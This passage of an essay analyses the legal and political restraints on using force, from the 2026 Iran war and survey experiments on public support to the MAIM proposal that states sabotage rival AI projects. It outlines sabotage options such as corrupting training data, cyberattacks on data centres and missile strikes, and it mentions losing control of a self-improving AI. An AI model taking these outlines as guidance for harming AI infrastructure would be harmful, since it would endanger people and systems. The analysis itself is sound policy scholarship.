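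Britain's permission covered only missile sites that Iran had used against countries outside the original conflict. It did not allow flights from British bases to protect Israel, or even American forces in the region, according to Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026). Chatham House doubted that anyone could apply this rule, since the same launcher might fire at Israel one day and at Kuwait the next. American forces also run their offensive and defensive missions through the same bases and command systems, according to Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* (2026). On 20 March Britain widened the permission to sites that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate* (2026).

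National interest can explain much of this. Britain had little reason to join an offensive war it had not chosen, and much more reason to help once Iran was firing at its friends and its own troops. The limits on targets are harder to explain that way. Britain would not have barred American pilots from protecting American troops if it had wanted only to please Washington, and it would have kept the bases closed if it had wanted only to stay out of the war. Starmer's government was trying to avoid legal responsibility for an unlawful attack, a risk that had also worried the Foreign Office in 2003 over the same two bases.

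The result also depended on who gave the legal advice. Rozenberg reports in *UK will defend its allies* that Lord Wolfson, the opposition's chief legal spokesman, denied that international law required Britain to refuse. Blair's government, advised by a different Attorney General, had found a legal case for a much larger war.

### Spain and the other allies

Spain went further than Britain and did not reverse its decision. It refused to let the United States use the jointly run bases at Rota and Morón for the war. Within days 15 American aircraft left the bases, at least seven of them for Germany, according to Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). At the end of March Spain confirmed that it had also closed its airspace to flights connected with the war. Its defence minister, Margarita Robles, called the war "profoundly illegal" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution,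 2026). The prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had already quarrelled with Trump over military spending, so he may have had political as well as legal reasons.

Because of these refusals, refuelling aircraft had to move, and AVweb's *Spain Bars U.S. Iran-Related Military Flights From Its Airspace* reports that long-range flights had to take other routes, some over the Atlantic. But before the attack, dozens of American fighters and tankers had passed through the Spanish bases on their way to the Middle East, according to Militarnyi's *Spain Refuses to Provide USA with Air Bases for Strikes on Iran*. Other allies could also make up for what Spain withheld, as Germany did by receiving some of the tankers. DW reports that Italy and France did not let American aircraft use their bases or airspace to attack Iran either.

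The Gulf states hosting American forces said they had not allowed attacks on Iran from their bases, and several had tried to talk Washington out of the war. Fear of Iranian missiles probably explains their position better than law does. Some may have helped more than they admitted. Friendly fire shot down three American fighters supporting the campaign over Kuwait, which suggests Kuwait had at least opened its airspace.

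When Trump asked allies to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, many refused to join while the war lasted. By the end of March, 22 countries had agreed only to escort tankers after the fighting or to support defensive operations. D’Alessandra attributes these limits to worries about legal liability, but the countries would have adopted the same policy if they had simply wanted to keep their ships away from Iranian missiles.

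### Lawyers and Congress in Washington

American lawyers had much less influence on the decision. Trump reportedly came close to attacking Iran in January, soon after the raid on Venezuela, but waited because Israel and American commanders thought their defences against retaliation were not ready. The attack reportedly came when it did in February because of a chance to kill Khamenei. Neither the delay nor the February timing was decided on legal grounds. Rubio put his pre-emption argument to congressional leaders in secret before the attack, so the administration had prepared a justification, but this does not show that lawyers changed the plan.

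The United States sent its formal explanation to the Security Council ten days after the attack began, although the Charter requires an immediate report, and Rubinstein's memorandum took more than seven weeks. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force, who might have objected. In January, Trump had said, "I don't need international law." Koh's theory predicts little restraint in these conditions, but the United States still sent the Security Council a letter and published a legal opinion.

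Members of Congress argued mainly about the American constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. After the June 2025 strikes, the Senate voted 53 to 47, almost entirely along party lines, against taking up a bill to bar further hostilities with Iran. Both chambers narrowly rejected similar measures in March 2026.

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress has approved them. Lewis and Zengerle of Reuters reported that the State Department posted Rubinstein's memorandum on its website little more than a week before that deadline, without sending it to the media. Finucane objected that if the war had been going on since June 2025, as Rubinstein claimed, the 60 days had run out long before.

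### A Security Council that condemned only Iran

At the Security Council's emergency meeting in June 2025, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes, while China, Russia, Pakistan and others doubted or denied that they were legal. The Council condemned neither the United States nor Israel. It had condemned Israel for its strike on Osirak, but the United States had voted for that resolution.

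In March 2026 the UN Security Council adopted a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained (Mishra, 2026, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). Bahrain's draft had 135 other states as co-sponsors (The Online Citizen, 2026, *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan*). The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes (AFP, 2026).

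The criticism of Iran was justified. Iran had a right to defend itself, but bombing hotels and commercial ports in neighbouring countries did nothing to stop the attack on it. The resolution did not mention the attack that had started the war. On the same day, Russia proposed a draft urging all parties to stop fighting, without naming any of them. It received four votes, with two against and nine abstentions, so it would have failed even without a veto. Latvia said it agreed with the text's aims but would not support a proposal from a state that was itself violating the Charter every day.

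Nine members of the Security Council could have sent the matter to the General Assembly, as the Council had done over Suez and Ukraine, but the much milder Russian draft resolution had won only four votes.

Some scholars think this muted reaction means that governments are starting to treat certain wars as "illegal but legitimate", or to accept a right of "self-preservation" against extreme threats. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* disagrees, arguing that the Charter's ban still plainly serves the interests of most UN members. Silence is poor evidence for either view, since a government may say nothing because it approves, depends on American protection, or dislikes Iran.

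### Costs of the war and costs of breaking the law

The experts' letter put the war's cost to American taxpayers at between $1 billion and $2 billion a day. By the end of March, at least 13 American service members and nearly 2,000 people across the region had died, and oil prices had risen steeply. The war was unpopular with Americans, who were paying more for fuel and food.

Almost none of this depended on the law. Iran would have fired missiles and obstructed the strait even if the Security Council had authorised the attack. At most, the attack's illegality caused the difficulties that a lawful war would have avoided, such as the closed bases, the longer flights, the restrictions on British airfields and some of the lack of help in the strait, but allies also had other reasons to hold back.

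Much of the diplomatic pressure came from the United States and was directed at its allies. Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain for refusing to let American forces use its bases, and Rubio questioned what the United States gained from NATO if members would not let those forces use their territory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An ally asked to support a strike on AI would have to weigh the legal risk of agreeing against the risk of American punishment for refusing.

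As in 2003, allies had influence in 2026 because the United States was fighting a long campaign. A short raid on data centres would probably be more like the June 2025 strikes. The bombers in those strikes flew from Missouri and a submarine launched the missiles, so no ally could have stopped the operation by closing a base. If China retaliated, the United States would need allied airfields, tankers and ships, but the first strike would already have happened.

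## Survey experiments on illegality and public support for strikes

Survey experiments can measure how much a military action's illegality affects public support for it. Polls could not show this for the 2003 invasion of Iraq because people had so many other reasons to dislike it. In the experiments, researchers describe the same military action to everyone, but tell a randomly chosen group that it is illegal or lacks the UN Security Council's approval. The groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference in their support is the effect of the added information. If voters turn against illegal strikes, an elected government has a reason to obey the law even when nobody abroad can punish it.

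### A worked example

In *Social Cues*, the political scientist Jonathan Chu (2025) gave 1,000 Americans a mock news article about a foreign conflict in which armed groups had killed thousands of civilians. In the article, the American government wanted to intervene. One group read that NATO and the Security Council both opposed the intervention, another that only NATO supported it, and another that both supported it.

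Support was 26.4 percentage points higher when NATO backed the intervention than when neither NATO nor the UN Security Council did. The Council's approval, which unlike NATO's would make the intervention legal, added only another 4.3 points.

Each group had about 333 people. If roughly half of each group supports the intervention, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(0.25/333 + 0.25/333), or about 7.6 points. NATO's effect is therefore probably between 19 and 34 points. The Council's is probably between about −3 and +12, so it could be zero or large enough to matter in a close vote. To get a margin of 3 points, Chu would have needed about 2,100 people in each group.

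### Results from other experiments

Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011), in *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, found a large effect when both bodies endorsed a hypothetical American intervention, but they always varied the two endorsements together. Tago and Ikeda (2013), in *An 'A' for Effort*, asked Japanese people about an American attack and varied what they were told had happened at the Security Council beforehand. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace tested the effect of criticism of a real campaign, the American drone strikes on suspected terrorists, and summarised the results in *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, published by OpenGlobalRights. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, studied when people want to punish a foreign government accused of aggression or human rights abuses.

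| Study | Who answered | What the researchers varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grieco and colleagues | Americans, by telephone | Joint approval by NATO and the Council | Support rises 24 to 27 points |
| Chu, Japanese surveys | 7,852 Japanese | Approval of an American intervention by NATO or the Council | Support rises 16 points with NATO alone, 7 with the Council alone |
| Tago and Ikeda | About 2,270 Japanese | Whether the United States asks the Council, and the result | Support is higher if it asks, even if Russia and China veto |
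| Kreps and Wallace | About 2,000 Americans | The UN or Human Rights Watch objects that drone strikes violate sovereignty or fail to protect civilians | Support falls 6 to 8 points |
| Morse and Pratt | About 2,800 Americans | The accused government pleads special circumstances, such as self-defence against terrorism | Support for punishment falls by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary |

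Another of Chu's surveys isolates illegality more cleanly than any of these comparisons. About half of its 761 American respondents read an extra sentence saying that the intervention would need the Security Council's authorisation to be legal. The sentence lowered support when NATO and the Council both opposed the intervention, but had little effect when NATO favoured it. American polls from the 1990s show a similar pattern, with 53 per cent supporting intervention in Kosovo without the Council's authorisation and 57 per cent supporting intervention in Bosnia with it.

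Evidence from China and Russia is thinner. In online experiments in both Brazil and China, UN approval raised support for force and mattered more than whether the target was a democracy. In later surveys of 4,008 and 3,193 Chinese people, Russia's invasion of Ukraine modestly increased support for using force, which suggests that one power's illegal war can make another country's public more willing to fight.

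In Russia, *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?* surveyed 1,507 people about using nuclear weapons against NATO, but it did not test the effect of legality. Russians' survey answers are also hard to trust. In *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) used a list experiment, in which people report how many statements they agree with but not which ones. They found that a significant share of Russians were probably hiding their real views of the war in Ukraine.

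### Why approval changes opinion

Chu found that NATO's approval mattered more than a Security Council vote in both the United States and Japan. If people were simply respecting the law, the Council's vote should matter more, because only the Council can make a humanitarian intervention legal. Respect for the law also makes the Japanese reaction to vetoes hard to explain, since an American attack after a Russian and Chinese veto is just as unlawful as one without a vote.

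The drone experiment is better evidence that people respect the law, because legal criticism reduced support about twice as much as criticism of the strikes' effectiveness. But one of the two legal criticisms was that the strikes did too little to prevent civilian deaths, and people may object to that without caring about the law. openDemocracy's *When it comes to drones, do Americans really care about international law?* pointed out that the experiment does not explain why people care about international law.

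Another explanation is that people take approval as evidence that a war is wise. Most voters know little about a distant conflict, so they may trust the judgement of governments that know more. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman 2009) examines how authorisation can increase public support in this way. The Council's approval should be especially informative because Russia and China rarely want to help the United States fight. Yet Japanese respondents who saw the Council as more independent were not significantly more influenced by it. Chu also told some Americans how much an intervention would cost, how many lives it would save and that it would not involve ground troops. NATO's effect stayed at about 26 points, so guesses about those things cannot explain most of it.

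People may also want to know that their allies are on their side. Using a statistical model, Chu estimated how much of NATO's 26.4-point effect came from each of several beliefs:

- that the intervention would help America's reputation: 6.7 points
- that other countries would take part: 3.9 points
- that it would stop the crisis from spreading: 3.2 points
- that it was consistent with humanitarian norms: 1.5 points
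- that few Americans would die: 1.3 points
- that other countries would not retaliate: 0.6 points

The model left 9.2 points unexplained. These figures are rough because the experiment randomized NATO's position but could not randomize people's beliefs. Still, allied approval seems to matter more than allied troops, since Americans who associated NATO with the military were no more influenced by it than others. LSE's *Ignore the vetoes and forget about coalitions of the willing* (2015) reports that Japanese respondents cared more about the process at the UN than about how many countries had joined the United States. Chu suggests that after a veto, the respondents discounted Russia and China because democratic allies such as Britain and France had agreed.

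Of the three explanations, allied approval therefore fits humanitarian wars best. It may matter less for a strike on a nuclear power. The armed groups in Chu's scenario could not bomb American cities, so respondents had little reason to think about retaliation. If the target were a Chinese data centre, respondents would probably care much more about whether the strike was wise.

### When breaking the law saves one's own side

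The American political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino got a much bleaker result in 2017. They asked Americans to imagine a war, started by Iran, in which the United States could either invade and lose about 20,000 soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. Close to 60 per cent said they would approve of the bombing, and about as many approved when the death toll was 2 million.

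That experiment concerned the law on how to fight. Iran had attacked first in the scenario, so the experiment did not test whether Americans object to starting an unlawful war. But it suggests that many people will accept grave violations if they believe the alternative is heavy losses on their own side. A president who bombed a rival's AI project would probably describe the choice in the same way, as one between a few deaths at a data centre and millions of American deaths.

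Americans also judge wars by moral principles, not only by their consequences. In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026) gave 3,360 Americans ten scenarios each about rescuing a threatened minority. Support was higher when the minority wanted to be rescued, even if the intervention was unlikely to cost anything. The experiment tested consent as a moral principle, not a legal rule, but the result makes it more plausible that some people also object to illegality for its own sake.

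### Partisan argument and the Iran war

People in a typical survey experiment read one message and answer questions minutes later, whereas in a real crisis they hear the president and the opposition argue for weeks. Strezhnev, Simmons and Kim (2019), in *Rulers or Rules*, came closer to a real crisis by testing messages about international law against a national leader's support for a policy that broke it. The legal messages still changed some voters' minds in the United States, Australia and India. But the policy concerned refugees, and people may trust their leaders more when the issue is an enemy attack. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, found that on some foreign policy issues only messages attributed to a political party changed opinion.

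American opinion on the legality of the Iran war split largely by party. In the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll's *Poll on Iran War July 2026* (2026), 39 per cent of 1,019 adults called the war illegal under international law, 19 per cent called it legal and 40 per cent did not know. Among Democrats 61 per cent called it illegal, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. The international lawyers' open letter against the war had appeared three months earlier, so the large share who did not know suggests that expert opinion did not reach many people.

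These answers do not show that illegality made the war unpopular. Someone who already disliked the war, or President Trump, had a reason to call it illegal. People also had plenty of other objections:

- YouGov's *Americans think war with Iran will last months or more* (2026) found that only 25 per cent thought Iran had posed an immediate threat to the United States.
- Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,507 adults in late March and found that higher petrol prices were their leading concern.
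- In Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran*, most people expected military action to start a wider regional war.

Most people in the survey by Smeltz and colleagues also thought the president needed Congress's approval first. This legal objection comes from the US Constitution, so a US administration that struck an AI project without asking Congress might face more trouble at home over domestic law than over Article 2(4).

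The war began without the surge of public support that presidents often receive when fighting starts. *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran* (Lange, 2026) reported that 27 per cent approved of the opening strikes and 43 per cent disapproved, in a poll that finished interviewing before the military announced any American deaths. KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reported that 55 per cent of Republicans approved, but 42 per cent said they would be less likely to support the campaign if it harmed American troops. Republican support depended more visibly on American losses than on any Security Council action.

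### Whether leaders listen

Public opinion can restrain a government only if its leaders care about it. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) presented members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis and varied what the public wanted. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and they expected ignoring voters to do them serious political harm. Kreps and Wallace think public opinion has more influence on whether a government can continue using force than on whether it starts.

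The Iran war fits that more limited claim at best. Trump attacked without majority support. Fighting had resumed by July, although 52 per cent of Americans in the University of Maryland Critical Issues Poll wanted the United States to end the war and take no further action unless Iran attacked American forces. Another 24 per cent thought the United States should act whenever the White House considered it necessary. Maxey, a political scientist who studied the legacy of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, argues that the main problem for American democracy is that leaders misuse public consent or avoid asking for it.

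Allied governments may be more responsive, but concerns other than law can also persuade their voters. Stanford University's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* (2026) reports an experiment in which reminders of Japan's need for Middle Eastern oil increased support for sending forces to the Strait of Hormuz. Most Japanese still opposed military action.

### What applies to a strike on AI

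The few experiments about attacking AI projects have been tiny. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot posted on the forum LessWrong, recruited 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. About half imagined being an American president who learns that a Chinese AI system has begun improving itself rapidly and will soon control China's military, and whose advisers unanimously recommend a strike. About 8 of these 21 respondents (38 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 21 points) would have authorised it. *Mikko's Shortform* described a similar scenario tested on about 40 Americans. Both experiments were designed to test whether imagining a crisis makes people more favourable to international co-operation, and neither varied whether the strike was legal.

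Voters would learn about a sudden open strike only after it had happened, and the Security Council and NATO would probably not have voted on it. Chu's results suggest that support would then start low and that legal criticism would reduce it further. But if NATO governments endorsed the strike the next morning, the legal criticism might lose most of its effect. Public disapproval would come after the data centre had been destroyed, so it could prevent the attack only if the president expected it and cared.

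A covert strike would give voters even less influence, because they cannot object to an operation they do not know about. If another country accused the attacker, the attacker could deny responsibility. Morse and Pratt found that a denial made Americans less certain that a foreign government was guilty and less willing to punish it. This effect disappeared when the UN said that physical evidence and witnesses confirmed the attack. After cyber sabotage of an AI project, the UN might have no such evidence, or the victim might keep its own evidence secret to protect its intelligence sources.

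An attacker could do even better by admitting the attack and calling it self-defence. In the experiment, pleas of special circumstances reduced support for punishment more than denials did, and UN rebuttals only partly reversed the effect. Officials from the foreign and defence ministries of nine countries, including India, Nigeria and the Philippines, reacted much as the American public did. These respondents were judging another country's government, so the results apply best to countries deciding whether to punish the United States or China for a strike, and less well to Americans judging an attack by their own government.

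The drone experiment is a closer guide to American opinion because it concerned a partly secret campaign by the respondents' own government. That campaign had been running for years, so critics had time to make their case and voters could still hope to change the policy. Legal criticism is therefore more likely to limit a long series of sabotage operations than to prevent the first one.

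## Threats to sabotage rival AI projects, and what law could do to stop them

Covert sabotage is central to the best-known theory of how great powers will compete over AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage will discourage such bids. It called this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

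### The proposal

The theory starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a small lead could become overwhelming. The leading state might then find every enemy submarine or stop every enemy missile, which would end nuclear deterrence. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to act before the project is finished, because either outcome would threaten its survival.

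They also think sabotage would be fairly easy. Training takes place in huge data centres that nobody can currently defend against hypersonic missiles. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or bribed insiders could still get in. States would have a ladder of options:

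1. Espionage, such as reading an AI company's internal messages.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or on a nearby power plant.
4. Missile strikes or other physical attacks on data centres, which they consider "likely unnecessary".
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

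"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states make clear what would trigger each step in an escalation, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

In an appendix, the paper says it does not advocate attacking other countries' AI facilities. It compares itself to Cold War writing on mutual assured destruction, which analysed nuclear war without recommending it. This fairly describes how the paper treats missile strikes. But the paper also suggests that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, and proposes measuring progress by the number of critical software flaws that could be used to do so.

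### The missing legal test

The chapter on MAIM discusses the diplomatic effects of sabotage but not whether it would be lawful. It favours certain cyberattacks partly because they leave few traces and would cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". The rest of the paper does not cover the legality of such attacks either, and its section on legal frameworks is about the duties of AI agents, such as a duty not to lie.

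*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, uses more legal language. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence, which "can be considered an act of war", and that a threat to sabotage that pursuit can be proportionate.

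This argument has the same weakness as other cases for preventive force. Hendrycks and Khoja call a rival's project an imminent threat because of the power it would bring, not because the rival is about to attack.

The requirement of necessity is another obstacle to justifying force as self-defence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If those measures would protect the country, force would not be necessary, because it would not be the only effective defence.

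Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals know about the threat, and the threat itself could also be illegal under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre running an intelligence recursion would probably violate the Charter even if it never attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and predict that governments will have little trouble justifying sabotage once they understand superintelligence. Customary law can change this way, but only if other states accept the new practice. Most states have no leading AI project to protect and would gain little from a rule that lets great powers attack first, though some might accept one if they feared that a runaway AI would kill their people too.

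### Doubts about whether the threats would work

Strategists have mostly criticised MAIM on practical grounds. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states could not monitor each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which satellites cannot photograph. A government defending a strike in the Security Council would have the same difficulty showing what its rival was doing.

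In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI on their own, is a usable red line because most projections say it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that vague threats can also deter.

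Delaney's later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assigns probabilities to the theory's steps, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, the essay gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a series of steps can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is plausible.

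Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The attacker would then be the leading state, whereas MAIM usually assumes it is the state falling behind. A leader would have an even weaker legal case, because it would be bombing a rival for trying to build what it already had.

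### Spying and covert sabotage

A government can come under legal pressure from lawyers, allies, voters and courts, and from the fear of being treated the same way. How much this pressure can do depends on how far the government's action escalates the conflict.

Law can do very little to stop espionage. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, so a government's lawyers would have few grounds to object if their government read a rival lab's messages. The target state could charge the spies under its own criminal law, but would rarely get them into court.

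Covert sabotage is a harder legal question. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, found no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself. They argue that corrupting a rival's training data could be unlawful intervention, depending on its purpose. For example, it might be unlawful coercion if the United States corrupted Chinese data to dictate China's decisions.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage deters a rival only if the rival understands that the sabotage will continue until it changes its project. That makes the sabotage an attempt to dictate the rival's decisions. Sabotage that merely slows the project would be easier to defend in law, but it would not deter the rival because it would not convey that demand.

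Government lawyers are the only one of these restraints that can readily operate in secret. In the United States, the president must approve a covert action in writing and the administration must inform Congress's intelligence committees. The statute forbids covert actions that would violate the Constitution or American statutes, but has no provision on international law. The lawyers would probably change the method more often than they stopped the operation. Corn and Jensen think that carefully designed cyber tools could slow China's AI development without crossing any legal threshold. A lawyer who agreed with them might persuade planners to corrupt data instead of burning out a cooling system. That would reduce the danger to people nearby but also reassure officials that they could go ahead, much as Hurd's theory of law as a licence predicts.

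The other restraints depend on someone outside the government finding out about the operation. An ally cannot refuse to support an operation it has never heard of, and a court needs proof of who was responsible. Nicaragua had such proof partly because the CIA's role in the mining had become public. The victim of AI sabotage might not even realise it had been attacked. Training runs are unpredictable and sometimes go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues say would help conceal many cyberattacks.

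Discovering sabotage may not be enough for the law to stop it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Many commentators have argued that this was a use of force, but Corn and Jensen found that no state had said so.

The secrecy that makes sabotage attractive also removes most of the law's influence, because other governments cannot distrust, sue or take countermeasures against an attacker they cannot identify. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, by contrast, does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects sabotage will be deterred whoever carries it out.

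A government considering secret sabotage has to allow for the risk of exposure. Suppose sabotage would bring benefits worth 2, but the government would lose trust and agreements worth 10 if it were exposed. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 1 and sabotage is worthwhile, but at 30 per cent the expected loss is 3 and the government should hold back. Part of that loss would come from the illegality of the attack and part from anger at it, so even here the law would account for only some of the restraint.

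MAIM also gives outsiders a chance to question sabotage before it happens, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. If a government announced a sabotage policy, legislators and allies could demand its legal basis, as critics did after the 2002 US National Security Strategy. But a government could avoid such demands by hinting at sabotage without publishing a policy, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept strategic ambiguity as a tool of deterrence.

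### Overt cyberattacks and missile strikes

A cyberattack that wrecks a power plant does physical damage, so most lawyers would call it a use of force, and it might be serious enough to count as an armed attack. The damage would be visible, but it might be unclear who caused it. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. An attacker that expected to stay hidden would have as little reason as a covert saboteur to worry about legal criticism.

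If the attacker were known, it would have to explain itself, and fear of similar attacks on its own data centres would restrain it more. Even then, it might expect a milder reaction than for a missile strike. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour.

A missile strike would be public, so every form of legal pressure could operate, although much of it would come too late. Allies' influence would depend on the size of the operation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. An attacker that tried with conventional weapons would need a long campaign and probably foreign bases, which allies could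 refuse to provide on legal grounds, as Britain first did over Iran. Allies would have little say over a one-night raid on a few buildings.

| Rung | Probable legal status | Most likely source of legal restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban | Almost none |
| Covert sabotage | Usually not force; may be unlawful intervention | Government lawyers, and fear of exposure |
| Overt cyberattack | Force if it does serious physical damage | Fear of similar attacks, if the attacker is known |
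| Missile strike | Force, and almost certainly an armed attack | Allies, if the campaign needs their bases |
| Broader hostilities | Armed conflict | The law on how to fight |

The law may push governments towards secret sabotage. A president whose lawyers object to missile strikes but accept data poisoning has a reason to choose data poisoning. That is a benefit, because corrupting data doesn't kill anyone. But repeated sabotage could convince the victim that it is already under attack and lead it to retaliate openly.

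### Whether nuclear weapons would do the deterring

If the United States and China never bomb each other's data centres, nuclear weapons alone could explain it. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which said that the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than that response. American officials worried about a wider war even in 1964, when China had no bomb.

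One way to tell whether the law or nuclear deterrence restrains states is to compare targets that have the same legal protection but different nuclear protection. American companies are building large data centres in the Gulf, where the host states have no nuclear weapons. If China sabotaged American AI projects there but left similar sites in the United States alone, fear of retaliation would explain the difference better than Article 2(4) would. Restraint in both places would be better evidence that the law matters, though China might still fear an American response or want to keep its trade with the Gulf. Small acts of sabotage, such as corrupting a dataset, offer another test because no one would expect a nuclear response to them.

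Law and deterrence can also reinforce each other. A state's legal right to fight back after a missile strike makes its threat to do so more believable and makes it easier for allies to help.

Another obstacle, according to Wildeford and Delaney, is that people regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". For MAIM to work, they argue, governments would have to treat the largest training runs as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that most people do not yet see them that way. Both sides therefore accept that existing norms make an attack harder to justify, although neither attributes this to the UN Charter.

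### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third AWS site in Bahrain was damaged. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, a data centre research group, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. The strikes interrupted banking, payments and other services, and *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports that some disruption continued on 11 March.

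Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military. But according to Fortune (2026), Amazon said a drone had landed near that site, while its two sites in the Emirates were "directly struck". *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that American forces used AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but does not say whether the attacks affected their operations.

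On 31 March Iranian state media threatened more American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Two days later Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports that they called the strikes a response to the killing of Iranians, aimed at "disabling the terror machine". NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* says American or Israeli forces had reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March. If so, fear of similar attacks did not deter either side from striking data centres.

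The UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on Gulf states in March. Analysts were more concerned with how exposed digital infrastructure was. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, said the strikes had created global uncertainty about the resilience and security of that infrastructure.

These attacks are a poor precedent for a preventive strike, because a war was already under way. The law on how wars are fought lets a party attack a building if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Iran's first explanation, that the Bahrain site did military work, at least addresses this test, but its April explanation, revenge for earlier killings, does not. Iran would also have to justify using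 force on the territory of Gulf states that said they had not allowed attacks on Iran from their bases.

A state planning a preventive strike in peacetime has to show that the law allows it to use force at all. Proof that a data centre runs software for the rival's army would not be enough, because armies may lawfully use computers in peacetime. There is also no sign that Iran was trying to stop the training of a dangerous model.

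The Gulf strikes may still make later attacks easier. Most attacks on nuclear plants happened during wars, and Delaney thinks strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In such a war, either government could call the other's AI data centres military targets and would have little need to justify its strikes as preventive.

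### American and Chinese talks on AI

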